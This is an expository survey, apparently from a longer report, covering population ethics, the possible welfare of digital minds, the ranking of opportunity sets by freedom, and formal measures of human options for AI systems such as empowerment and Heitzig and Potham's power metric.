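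His toy version has nine cells in a square. The eight outer cells stand for types of experience with high welfare, and the central cell stands for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An outer type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and the cells that touch it. A cell that receives x units has a brightness of x/(x + 1), and the world's value is the total brightness. Suppose the total welfare is 24. If all of it comes from one type in the middle of a side, six cells get 4 units each, and the world is worth 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the eight outer types contribute 3 units each, all nine cells receive some welfare and the world is worth about 6.4. However much welfare grows, the first world stays below 6, while the second can approach 9. The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because barely good experiences brighten only the central cell, so a world that contained nothing else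 would always be worth less than 1.

The full theory would have trillions of trillions of cells or more, and copies would start to lose value only when there were vast numbers of them. MacAskill says in replies to comments that two blissful clones are much better than one. The main argument for the view is that most people, if offered an extremely long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over the single best moment repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored.

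The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that a move from identical lives to varied ones makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that the saturation view is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or nature has value in itself already accepts claims of that kind. *The reified referent*, a reply to the view, develops Thornley's point by arguing that valuing a pattern nobody experiences amounts to inventing a person who experiences it. Thornley's objection seems stronger than MacAskill's answer, because someone who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in a varied world. MacAskill also suggests that, morally speaking, everyone may be living one life. That would remove the difference, but few people believe it.

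In a comment on MacAskill's forum post, Paolo Lammens calls it ad hoc to assume that barely good experiences occupy only a small part of the wheel, since they could be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill replies in the draft that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. He admits that this reply works less well for whole lives, because a life full of ecstasy and agony can be barely worth living overall. If experiences are the basic unit, a huge population of such "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent lives, but MacAskill does not find this version of the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant.

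If bad experiences also saturate, torturing one more person makes a world almost no worse if it already contains enough similar torture. Tobias Häberli, another commenter, points out that the torture is no less bad for the new victim. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers difficulties of this kind the strongest argument against his view. He notes that any rule that limits how bad a world can be has a similar problem when people act on expected value. Removing the limit would bring back the gambles that the view was meant to avoid.

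### Giving priority to suffering

Many people think that preventing misery matters more than creating an equal amount of happiness. The mildest formula for this view multiplies all welfare below zero by a weight greater than 1. Suppose a billion people live at level 8 and 100 million at level −5. The unweighted total is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 billion. If suffering counts ten times as much, the total falls to 8 − 5 = 3 billion, and with any weight above 16 it is negative. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering should count around four to ten times as much as happiness, given uncertainty about which moral view is correct.

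Stronger views deny that happiness can always make up for suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even if wonderful lives have positive value, it may not outweigh the worst parts of those lives, such as their most intense suffering. It also argues that the absence of such lives causes no problem. The philosopher Simon Knutsson considers it immoral to increase the welfare of people who are already well off in exchange for someone else's misery. Most of Gustaf Arrhenius's well-known impossibility theorems assume that a satisfactory theory must allow such trades. Knutsson rejects that assumption, so he doesn't think the theorems threaten his position.

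If only suffering counts, the best possible score is zero, and an empty world achieves it. Some less extreme views also count happiness but cap its total value, while suffering adds up without limit. On these views, enough lives that are very slightly worse than nothing can outweigh any amount of bliss. A defender could reply that only extreme suffering adds up without limit, but would then have to say where extreme suffering begins.

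Everyone in Hazardous, one of the four invented futures, has a welfare of 3, which could mean a quiet life with few pains or a life in which great joy slightly outweighs agony. The total rule counts these two lives the same, but applying a suffering-focused view requires separate figures for the good and bad parts of each life.

### Digital minds

Whichever rule people choose, most of the lives it applies to may not be human. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) combines guesses about demand with projections of computing power and finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the middle of the range, most would be companions, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on how many humans want them. In the less likely scenarios with the largest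 numbers, most would be workers and participants in simulations, since these don't each need a human to talk to.

Shiller defines a digital mind by traits that an observer could check, such as lasting goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether it feels anything. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use a stricter definition that requires subjective experience. They surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible at 90%, and the chance that someone will have created one at 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Assuming that the first is a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would match the capacity for welfare of a billion humans within five years of its creation. The sample probably overrepresented people who already took the subject seriously.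 However, Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the US public also put the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050 at 50%.

Even a small chance that digital minds matter morally can largely determine the expected total. Suppose 10 billion people live at level 8 alongside a trillion digital minds, and there is a 10% chance that the digital minds have welfare, in which case each is at level −1. Humans contribute 80 billion and the digital minds contribute 10% of −1,000 billion, so the expected total is −20 billion. If the digital minds were at +1, the expected total would be 180 billion. The average rule is much less sensitive. With the digital minds at −1, average welfare is 8 if they don't count and about −0.9 if they do, so the expected average is about 7.1.

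The experts disagreed on whether digital welfare would be positive or negative overall, but leaned slightly towards positive. Some expected developers to design digital minds for wellbeing, and others expected neglect, mistreatment or suffering during training. The length of a digital life also affects the total. A mind that runs for one pleasant task and is then shut down might have a lifetime welfare of 0.5. A trillion such minds would add 500 billion to the total, but with a critical level of 2 they would subtract 1,500 billion.

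It isn't even clear how many minds there would be. One model running on one group of chips could provide a hundred people with virtual friends, and those friends might be one mind or a hundred. Shiller counts a hundred, because each has its own relationship with a user. Shiller also tries counting minds by degree, scoring a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits and squaring the sum, so that a system with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7. That formula measures how much a system resembles something with moral status, which may have little to do with how much it can suffer.

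Researchers disagree about today's AI systems. Shiller thinks they could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some of today's AIs have wellbeing, and that we may never know for certain. Part of the uncertainty arises because the three accounts of welfare differ. A system that feels nothing has no welfare according to hedonism, but it might have some on a desire account if it has real desires. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that a computer could have welfare without experience, though few engaged with the published arguments that it could.

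In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds. The only leading AI company they knew of that had publicly acknowledged that current AI development might produce them was Anthropic, which had started a research programme on the welfare of its models. MacAskill predicted in an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), that AI rights and welfare would become a mainstream concern within five years. The surveyed experts were divided but leaned slightly towards banning the creation of digital minds until 2040. A ban would give people time to prepare, but the first digital minds might then arrive when AI was more powerful and mistakes were more harmful.

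## How can the options open to a person be counted?

Welfare measures assess the lives people actually lead, so an option that nobody takes counts only if it affects how those lives go. An options measure also counts untaken options, even if they have no such effect. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. She would choose it whether it was the only career open to her or one of a wide range of good ones, but many people would say that she is freer when she has the choice.

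Economists and philosophers have tried to turn this judgment into a ranking of opportunity sets. An opportunity set contains the options open to someone at a given time, from which the person picks one. The rankings cover only the range of options on offer, which the economist Amartya Sen calls the opportunity aspect of freedom. They leave out the process aspect, which concerns how the choice comes about. Jill would lose this second aspect if a village chief pressed her to become a teacher, or if an official chose her job for her.

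### From three axioms to a count

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms, which are conditions that they thought a ranking should meet:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only drive to work has exactly as much choice as someone who can only take the train.
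- Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that only one ranking meets all three conditions. Sets are ranked by their number of options, so a larger set always counts as offering more freedom than a smaller one, and sets of the same size tie.

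The proof can be illustrated with four options, a, b, c and d. The sets {a} and {b} tie because each has one option. Adding c to both shows that {a, c} ties with {b, c}. The sets {c} and {d} also tie, and adding b to both shows that {b, c} ties with {b, d}. So {a, c} ties with {b, d}, even though they share no options. Repeating these steps shows that all sets of the same size tie. By strict monotonicity, {a, b} ranks above {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Repeating this step shows that larger sets always rank above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle".

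Foster weakens the axioms to see which matters most. If an extra option never reduces freedom but need not increase it, only one more ranking becomes possible, on which all sets tie. If adding the same option to two unequal sets may also make them equal, a ranking can count options only up to a limit. With a limit of five, for example, a sixth option adds nothing. All these rankings still depend only on the number of options. Foster concludes that the result comes mainly from treating all single options alike. Treating them alike is reasonable if nobody knows anything about the options except that they are different, but people usually know which ones they prefer.

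The theorem only gives an order for one person's option sets. A count meets the axioms, and so does the logarithm of a count, such as the power in bits of the four invented futures. The objections to counting therefore apply to bits as well. The choice between counts and bits starts to matter when someone adds up the options of several people. Total power in bits is 1.5 times as high in Concentrated as in Open, but the sum of the raw counts is about 262,000 times as high.

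### What a count leaves out

Pattanaik and Xu saw that a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car. In *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, Bervoets and Gravel (2006) explain that this is a counterexample to independence, the assumption that two equally free sets of options remain equally free when the same option is added to both. Having only a blue car may offer as much freedom as having only a train, but a red car adds much less to the blue car than to the train.

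Strict monotonicity, the requirement that adding any option increases a person's freedom, is hard to defend when nobody would want the added option. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) repeats Sen's example of a person who has twelve equally good options and gains a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn. The number of options rises by one, but Pattanaik and Xu later wrote that even people who value freedom for its own sake would agree that this normally "would not constitute an increase in the agent's freedom".

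The same example raises a doubt about the remaining axiom, by which Jill, if she can only be a civil engineer, is exactly as free as someone who can only be beheaded at dawn. A defender could consistently say that neither has any choice, and that Jill is luckier but not freer. But then a count of options is a poor guide to how good a future is, unless something else measures what the options are worth. Everyone in Hazardous can attain 32 goals, and the count would be the same if 30 of them were ways of getting hurt.

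A count also treats every option as either fully open or closed. According to *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a summary of an article by Côté about weakness of will, options can be more or less accessible, but existing measures include only the two extremes. A heavy smoker, for example, may be able to quit, but only with enormous effort. Foster mentions that a measure could instead let an option belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1 and add up the degrees. Quitting might then count as 0.3 of an option.

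### Valuing a set by its best option

Economists normally value a set of options by the option that the person choosing most prefers. Adding the option of being beheaded at dawn then adds no value, because the person will pick something else. This assumes that the person controls the choice. Foster points out that if a mortal enemy were choosing, a set would be worth only as much as its worst option, and adding options could never help.

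The drawback of this rule is that it gives Jill's two situations the same score. If a government took away every career except her favourite, her score would not change.

Several hybrid rules try to account for both the quality and the number of options. One ranks sets by their best option and breaks ties by the number of options. Sen's rule places one set at least as high as another only if each option in the second set can be paired with its own option in the first that is at least as good. With five options in all, this leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided. Both rules still rank a set higher when being beheaded at dawn is added to it. Potoms and Lauwers avoid this by counting only the options that tie for best, so losing one of the twelve good options lowers the score and gaining the thirteenth has no effect. But if Jill has one clear favourite career, their rule ignores all the others.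 Foster objects that hybrid rules seem ad hoc without an explanation of why options a person would never choose are worth having.

Measures that rely on people's preferences have a further problem when those preferences change. In Costella's *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023), Bob can be a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government closes every medical school, and in time Bob comes to prefer farming. He has lost his best option according to his old preferences but nothing according to his new ones, so he seems to have become freer just by giving up on medicine. Anyone with enough influence over what people want could therefore raise a measure of this kind without giving them any new options.

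### Not knowing what one will want

Untaken options have an obvious use if people are unsure what they will want later. The economist David Kreps developed this idea in 1979 under the name "preference for flexibility", and Kenneth Arrow used it in 1995 to measure freedom. A person first gets an opportunity set, then finds out which taste they have, and then chooses. The score of a set is:

Value of a set = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × value of the best option under that taste)

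Suppose a person is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Option x is worth 10 under the first taste and 0 under the second, and option y is worth the reverse. Option z is worth 1 under either.

| Opportunity set | Best value under the first taste | Best value under the second taste | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| {y} | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| {x, y} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| {x, y, z} | 10 | 10 | 10 |
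| {x, z} | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

Having both x and y doubles the score, because the person can wait and choose whichever turns out better. Adding z to that pair leaves the score unchanged, but adding z to x alone raises it by 0.5, because z is then the better choice under the second taste. So the value of an option depends on what else is available.

The formula also handles the cars and the train. Suppose x is a blue car, y is a train, and a red car is worth the same as the blue one under both tastes. The two cars together score 5, and a car and a train score 10. The formula needs no separate measure of similarity, because options that are good under the same tastes can replace each other.

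These results hold only if people learn their taste before they choose. If they had to choose first, {x, y} would be worth only 5, the average value of either option. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst result would then have a reason to want z, which is never worth less than 1. Foster reports a similar example of Sen's, in which a safe option is valuable only to someone who can't delay the choice.

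Counting options is a special case of scoring a set by the expected value of its best option. It is the method someone would use if they had no idea what people were going to want. Suppose there are three options, every order of preference among them is equally likely, and an option is worth 3, 2 or 1 depending on whether it ranks first, second or third. Any single option then scores 2, any pair scores about 2.67, and all three together score 3. Larger sets always score higher and sets of the same size tie, which Foster notes is true for any number of options.

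The formula requires probabilities and a common scale for the values under different tastes. Foster describes a ranking that requires neither. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every possible taste, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. This ranks {x, y} above {x} and {y}, but it can't compare {x} with {y}. If every order of preference is possible, it can only rank a set above its own subsets. Open would then rank above Guarded only if its 16 goals included both of Guarded's.

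More fundamentally, flexibility loses its value as predictions improve. If the first taste has a probability of 90%, x alone scores 9, and adding y is worth 1 instead of 5. If the first taste is certain, adding y is worth nothing. An AI system that could perfectly predict each person's choice could therefore take away all their other options without lowering the score. Anyone who thinks people would still lose something must value choice for another reason, such as that people want to make their own decisions.

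### What a reasonable person might choose

In 1998, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a different solution, which is to count an option only if a reasonable person might consider it the best in the set. Being beheaded at dawn is therefore not counted. Medicine still counts as an option for Bob, whatever he now thinks of it, because a reasonable person might want to be a doctor.

Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a more general rule. They call an option "essential" to a set if removing it would reduce the set's freedom. To compare two sets, they combine them, find which options are essential to the combined set, and count how many of these each original set contains. If every option is always essential, the rule simply counts options. If each set has exactly one essential option, the rule in effect ranks sets by their best member.

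Unfortunately, the rule can rank sets of options in a circle. Suppose one hospital job is so good that no reasonable person who could have it would take any of three worse hospital jobs. Without it, each of the three would suit somebody. Music and farming always suit somebody. The three worse hospital jobs then beat music and farming by three essential options to two, music and farming beat the good hospital job by two to one, and the good hospital job beats the three worse ones by one to nil. A ranking is transitive if, whenever one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, the first also offers at least as much as the third. Puppe and Xu prove that their rule is transitive only if the essential options in every set are the ones that come top in a single ranking of options. They suggest that a ranking of freedom needs more information than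 which options are essential.

Deciding which preferences are reasonable is also hard. Costella reviews several suggestions, including preferences the person might have in future and those held by a large enough share of society, and reports that none has won general agreement. Another approach is to derive reasonable preferences from the person's own deeper values and identities. This is less likely to impose other people's standards, but Bob may not know how farming and medicine rank under each of his values, and an outside observer would find it even harder to tell.

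Costella proposes going back to people's actual preferences and using them for a different purpose. Choosing a job or a present can express what someone cares about, but only if they could have chosen something else. An option that Bob turns down can therefore still contribute to his freedom, and its value does not depend on uncertainty about his tastes. However, Costella assumes that an option adds this value only if it differs meaningfully from those already available, so someone has to decide which differences are meaningful.

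### How different the options are

Counting the options a reasonable person might choose may still treat a red car and a blue car as two full options, because reasonable people prefer different colours. Measures of diversity address this directly by accounting for how similar the options are. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give the example of a country with four nearly identical right-wing parties and one centrist party. A new left-wing party raises the count from five to six and gives voters much more variety. If the four similar parties were on the left instead, the count would rise by the same amount, but voters would gain very little variety.

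The simplest measure classes each pair of options as similar or dissimilar. It then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in a group are similar to each other, and counts the groups. Two cars make one group, and a car and a train make two. But the measure doesn't allow for degrees of similarity. Suppose a van is similar to both a small car and a bus, but the car and the bus are dissimilar. Adding the van to a choice between the car and the bus leaves the count at two.

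Bervoets and Gravel start from a ranking of all pairs of options by how dissimilar they are, and compare sets by their most dissimilar pair. In their example, someone can travel between two cities by bike, by car, on foot or by train, and walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair. The rule sensibly ranks a set containing only those two options above a set containing the bike, the car and the train. But it also ranks the two-option set equal to the set of all four, which Bervoets and Gravel call counterintuitive. They suggest breaking ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pair in each set, and so on.

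If the distances between options are numerical, each option's contribution can be added up. Bossert and colleagues describe a procedure that finds the option closest to any other, records that distance, removes the option and repeats. Suppose there are four options, where a and c are 1 unit apart, a, b and d are each 2 units from one another, b and c are 3 apart, and c and d are 4 apart. Both a and c have a neighbour at distance 1, but a's next neighbour is closer, so a is removed first and contributes 1. Then b is removed by the same rule and contributes 2. The distance between c and d adds 4, for a total of 7. Adding a near-copy of a, 0.1 away from it and the same distances from the other options, would raise the total only to 7.1, whereas a simple count would rise from four to five.

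The numbers are hard to establish. Bervoets and Gravel observe that biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but would hardly agree that it differs exactly twice as much. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead add up the value of all the attributes found in a set of options. If two cars differ only in colour, the second adds only the value of its colour, because the first already has its other attributes. But somebody must choose the attributes and decide how much each is worth.

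The example that caused problems for counting also causes problems for diversity measures. Being beheaded at dawn is very different from twelve pleasant ways to spend the morning, so adding it could raise a diversity score more than adding a thirteenth pleasant option would. Bossert and colleagues present diversity as one consideration among several and don't claim that it is good. It can't replace a judgment about which options are worth having.

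### The case for counting anyway

The philosopher Ian Carter accepts that some freedoms are worth more than others, but argues that freedom also has value simply as freedom. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett, 2015) explains Carter's distinction between the specific and non-specific value of a freedom. Specific value is the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion, while non-specific value does not depend on what the person is free to do. Carter links non-specific value to how much freedom someone has, which an observer can try to measure without judging the options.

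Garnett collects several reasons why a state might want such a measure. The state's judgments about how people should live may be wrong, and even if they are right, people can't know this unless others can challenge them in practice. Experiments in living lead to discoveries that benefit everyone, and acting on one's own judgment may be part of a good life. It may also be unfair to force people to live by values they reasonably reject. These reasons matter especially for the long-run future, because nobody can be confident about what people will have reason to want.

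They don't all support counting, however. Another philosopher, Matthew Kramer, replies that although people sometimes misjudge the worth of a freedom, they very often get it right. The chance of error is a reason for caution, but most people need little caution to judge that being beheaded at dawn is a bad option. Garnett himself favours a measure with two parts, one for how valuable particular freedoms are and one that is neutral about their value. The weight each part should get depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are.

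It is also unclear whether the neutral part should be a count. Garnett concludes that a neutral measure should include a pure count, and argues against the objection that the reasons for neutrality seem to favour variety over number. For example, someone who is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel may be wrong, and a train is better insurance against that mistake than a red car. Similarly, a state might let only heterosexual couples marry, but let them choose from many fonts and layouts for the licence. Couples would have many options, but the state would still prevent people from trying different ways of life or showing others that their judgments are mistaken.

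Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, suggests that separating freedom from freedom of choice may settle some of these disputes, including the one about similar options. A second car could then add to what a person is free to do while adding almost nothing to their freedom of choice. This makes the count easier to defend but less useful, because most people who want to preserve human options presumably care more about the choice between a car and a train than about the colour of the car.

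### What makes two options different

Counting options requires deciding where one option ends and the next begins. The economist Robert Sugden argues that no one can do this neutrally, so even a purely numerical measure depends on some view of what matters. Garnett thinks the liberal reasons for valuing freedom can answer this objection too. But those reasons are themselves values, though people with very different aims can share them.

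Measured power depends on how finely goals are divided. In the invented future Guarded, each person can attain two goals, which is 1 bit of power. If each goal could be attained in 16 slightly different ways, and someone listed every way as a separate goal, the total would be 32 goals, or 5 bits. Guarded would then tie with Hazardous, though nobody in Guarded could do anything new. The same problem arises whenever researchers compute power in bits from a model of the world, because they must first list the possible goals.

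Listing options in as much physical detail as possible can inflate the count with differences that don't matter to the person choosing. Garnett describes a fridge with 50 identical cans of Coke and another with 500. The second offers ten times as many cans to take, but hardly anyone would care. Merging all identical items would fix this case. But a collector may care a great deal about small differences that other people can't see, so the right amount of detail depends on who is choosing and why.

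Any count therefore depends on value judgments, but some counts depend on them more than others. Deciding that farming and medicine are different careers takes a much weaker judgment than deciding which is the better life, and people who disagree about which is better can usually agree that they are different. Excluding options that practically nobody would want also takes only a weak judgment. Measures that rely on such judgments are more neutral than measures that rank every option by its worth.

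Sometimes, though, people disagree about the differences themselves. Officials who believed that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman would not list same-sex marriage as a missing option. Their count would show no loss from the ban, even though it would rise with trivial additions such as a new font.

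## How can human options be computed from a model of the world?

An AI system that had to take account of people's options at every step would need to compute them from a model of the world, rather than rely on a list written by hand. Such a model contains the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given what everyone does. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure people's options using such a model. They disagree mainly over whether the calculation should also include a person's possible goals.

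### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a measure without goals. Designers normally have to invent a utility function for each new task and then adjust it, and the three computer scientists wanted something more universal. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what happens next. Simplified slightly from *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025), the formula is:

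Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that someone learns about A by seeing S′, or about S′ by seeing A. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, including at random.

Suppose a person faces two doors that lead to different rooms. If they choose by tossing a fair coin, an observer who sees which room they enter learns which door they took, which is 1 bit of information. No other way of choosing gives more, so the person's empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors open onto the same corridor, the observer learns nothing and empowerment is 0. Adding a third door to one of the two original rooms would leave empowerment at 1 bit. If each of the two doors leads to the wrong room 10% of the time, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If the doors are reliable and each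 room has two more doors leading to new rooms, a person with two moves can reach four places, so their empowerment is 2 bits.

Because the formula takes a maximum, someone who always uses the left-hand door still has 1 bit. Empowerment therefore counts options that nobody takes, such as the careers Jill would never choose. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as measuring the options "available and visible" to an organism. The options have to be visible because the paper's version uses what the organism senses afterwards, so someone who could not tell the two rooms apart would have 0 bits.

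Empowerment can also be computed for things that aren't organisms. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (2025) applies it to a grid of spins that each point up or down. A spin has 1 bit of empowerment when flipping reverses what it senses of its neighbours, and 0 bits when flipping changes nothing because the neighbours cancel out.

Because the measure doesn't depend on goals, it was attractive for AI assistants, which often guess wrongly what a person wants. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues added a person's empowerment to an assistant's training so that the assistant would not have to infer the person's goal. Empowerment is hard to calculate, so they used a substitute based on how much the end states vary when actions are random.

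But a measure that ignores goals also counts useless influence. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot chooses between two control panels for a person. The person has three moves and might want any one of four things. The first panel has seven switches that do nothing useful. At each move the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. On the second panel the switches are frozen, but the person can get any of the four things for certain. They can get one of them at any of the three moves, or get nothing, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would pick the first panel, where the person can get nothing they want, and each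 extra switch would increase that panel's advantage. The example is artificial, but most of what people could influence in real life also has nothing to do with their goals. They care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each speck of dust lies.

Empowerment also doesn't measure whether actions do what people expect. If someone swaps the signs on the two doors, a person who trusts the signs will always enter the wrong room. An observer can still infer from the room which door the person chose, so empowerment is still 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a related quantity, goal revelation, has the same flaw. It measures how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. With two possible goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits for a panel that delivers the intended outcome 90% of the time, and also for one that delivers the other outcome 90% of the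 time.

Empowerment and goal revelation usually agree when no such traps are built in. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were swapped. States with high empowerment also tended to have high goal revelation, but the same state ranked highest on both in only 58% of environments.

### What an AI's actions rule out

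Impact measures are meant to keep an AI system cautious while it works on a task, by penalising it for moving the world away from a baseline. Two of them concern the options that the system's actions close off. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is based on which states the system can still reach. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, is based on how well the system could still pursue other objectives. Both would penalise demolishing the only bridge over a river if the system could not rebuild it.

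Heitzig and Potham object that both measures take the AI system's point of view. If a robot locks a gate and keeps the only key, it can still go everywhere it could before, but the people outside cannot. A penalty for disturbing the baseline also gives the robot no reason to open a gate that was locked when it arrived.

### Goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham describe their measure as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, but they apply it to people. The bits in the four invented futures come from this measure, and every goal in those futures was either certain or impossible. The full version also covers goals that a person might fail to attain.

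The computation requires a set of possible goals and a model of human behaviour, as well as the model of the world. Each goal is defined as the set of states in which it counts as attained. The model of human behaviour gives the probability of each action for a person with a certain goal in a certain state, and it can include mistakes, habits and social norms. Heitzig and Potham do not give the robot beliefs about which goal a person actually has, because human goals change and nobody can reliably identify them from behaviour. The best-known alternative, the assistance game, assumes that a person has a true utility function, which an AI system learns by interacting with them.

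For each goal, the robot calculates how capable the person would be of attaining it if they tried. This capability, C, has three cases:

- C = 1 if the goal is already attained.
- C = 0 if the world has reached a final state without the goal being attained.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the expected value of C in the next state.

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so a goal that takes longer to attain counts for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal is to be in a garden behind a stiff door. In the garden, C is 1. At the door, the person has one try, with an 80% chance of opening it, so C is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One step earlier, if the person is sure to reach the door, C is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648. The calculation continues backwards in this way to the present. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of C from six axioms. Because the axioms do not fully determine the formula, they say they chose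 the simplest one that fits.

A person's power, I, combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. Seven more axioms lead to this formula. One requires power to add up across unrelated parts of life. For example, a person who can be sure of reaching either of two goals at work and either of two at home has 1 bit of power in each area, and the four combinations should count as 2 bits. The formula contains a logarithm so that these amounts add up. Another axiom, neutrality, makes every goal count equally. The formula therefore treats a good career and a beheading alike, as Pattanaik and Xu's count does, and is open to the same objection unless whoever draws up the goals excludes the beheading.

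Power falls, as one would hope, when the signs on the doors are swapped and the behaviour model has people trusting them, because C is then 0 for each room they might want to enter. Power also falls when people make mistakes. Someone who takes the intended door only 90% of the time has about 0.7 bits of power when ζ is 2, but their empowerment is still 1 bit because the doors work perfectly.

### Range and reliability

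The exponent ζ determines how much an unreliable option is worth. When ζ is 1, the formula adds up probabilities, so many unlikely options can make up for one certain option. A higher ζ shrinks small probabilities more than large ones.

| What the person can attain | Power if ζ = 1 | Power if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One goal for sure | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two goals for sure | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Four goals, each with a 50% chance | 1 bit | 0 bits |
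| Four goals, each with a 25% chance | 0 bits | −2 bits |

The third row could describe someone with two buttons, each of which tosses a coin between two prizes. With ζ at 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Heitzig and Potham think that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, and this judgment rules out ζ = 1. (The table leaves out goals that are already attained. Their main version requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which prevents power from going below zero.)

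They favour ζ = 2 because of a symmetry in the last row, where four outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, so chance alone determines the result. A person who could choose any of the four for certain would have 2 bits, so it seems fitting that complete helplessness should score −2, and only ζ = 2 gives that score. This argument appeals to elegance and gives no independent reason to think that two sure goals are better than three goals with an 80% chance each, which ζ = 2 implies because 3 × 0.8² is 1.92, less than 2.

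The choice of ζ can change how futures rank. In Hazardous, each person can attain 32 goals for sure, and in Open 16. Suppose each goal in Hazardous had a 70% chance of success instead. With ζ at 1, each person there would have about 4.5 bits, more than the 4 bits in Open. With ζ at 2, they would have just under 4 bits, so Open would rank higher.

### How an AI that raised power would behave

Heitzig and Potham have the robot "softly" maximise long-term power, favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the best. A parameter β sets how strongly the robot favours higher scores. Each additional bit of score multiplies an action's odds by 2^β, so an action worth one bit more than another is twice as likely to be chosen when β is 1 and 32 times as likely when β is 5. When the score is right, a lower β makes the robot choose worse actions more often.

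They then work out what such a robot would do in several toy models, each with one person and a few states. These results are mathematical, and nobody has observed this behavior in a system that assists real people.

The robot would offer a limited menu, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Suppose each of k options leads to a different goal, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. In the model, the chance of picking the intended option is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β now stands for how reliably the person chooses. The person has most power when the menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. If ζ is 2 and β is 3, that is about 19 options, which give the person 2.4 bits of power, compared with 1.8 bits for 5 options and 1.5 bits for 100.

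However, a person with 19 options would pick the one they intended only 53% of the time. When ζ is 2 and β is fairly high, the best menu always gives a success rate of roughly one half. Most people would probably find such a menu too long. With ζ at 3, the robot would offer about ten options and the success rate would be about 70%. The formula assumes that people do worse with long menus, and experiments would have to test whether they do.

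The robot would also ask for confirmation. In the paper's example, a person wants it to do either A or B and says the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers in a row it will require, and starts again if the answers differ. With γ at 0.99, acting on the first order gives the person a capability of 0.891. Asking once for confirmation raises it to 0.964, because the robot would do the wrong thing only if the person made the same mistake twice in a row. Asking twice lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because the extra delay and extra chances to slip outweigh the added protection. So the robot asks once and then obeys, and it never delays forever, because then the person could attain neither goal. A robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

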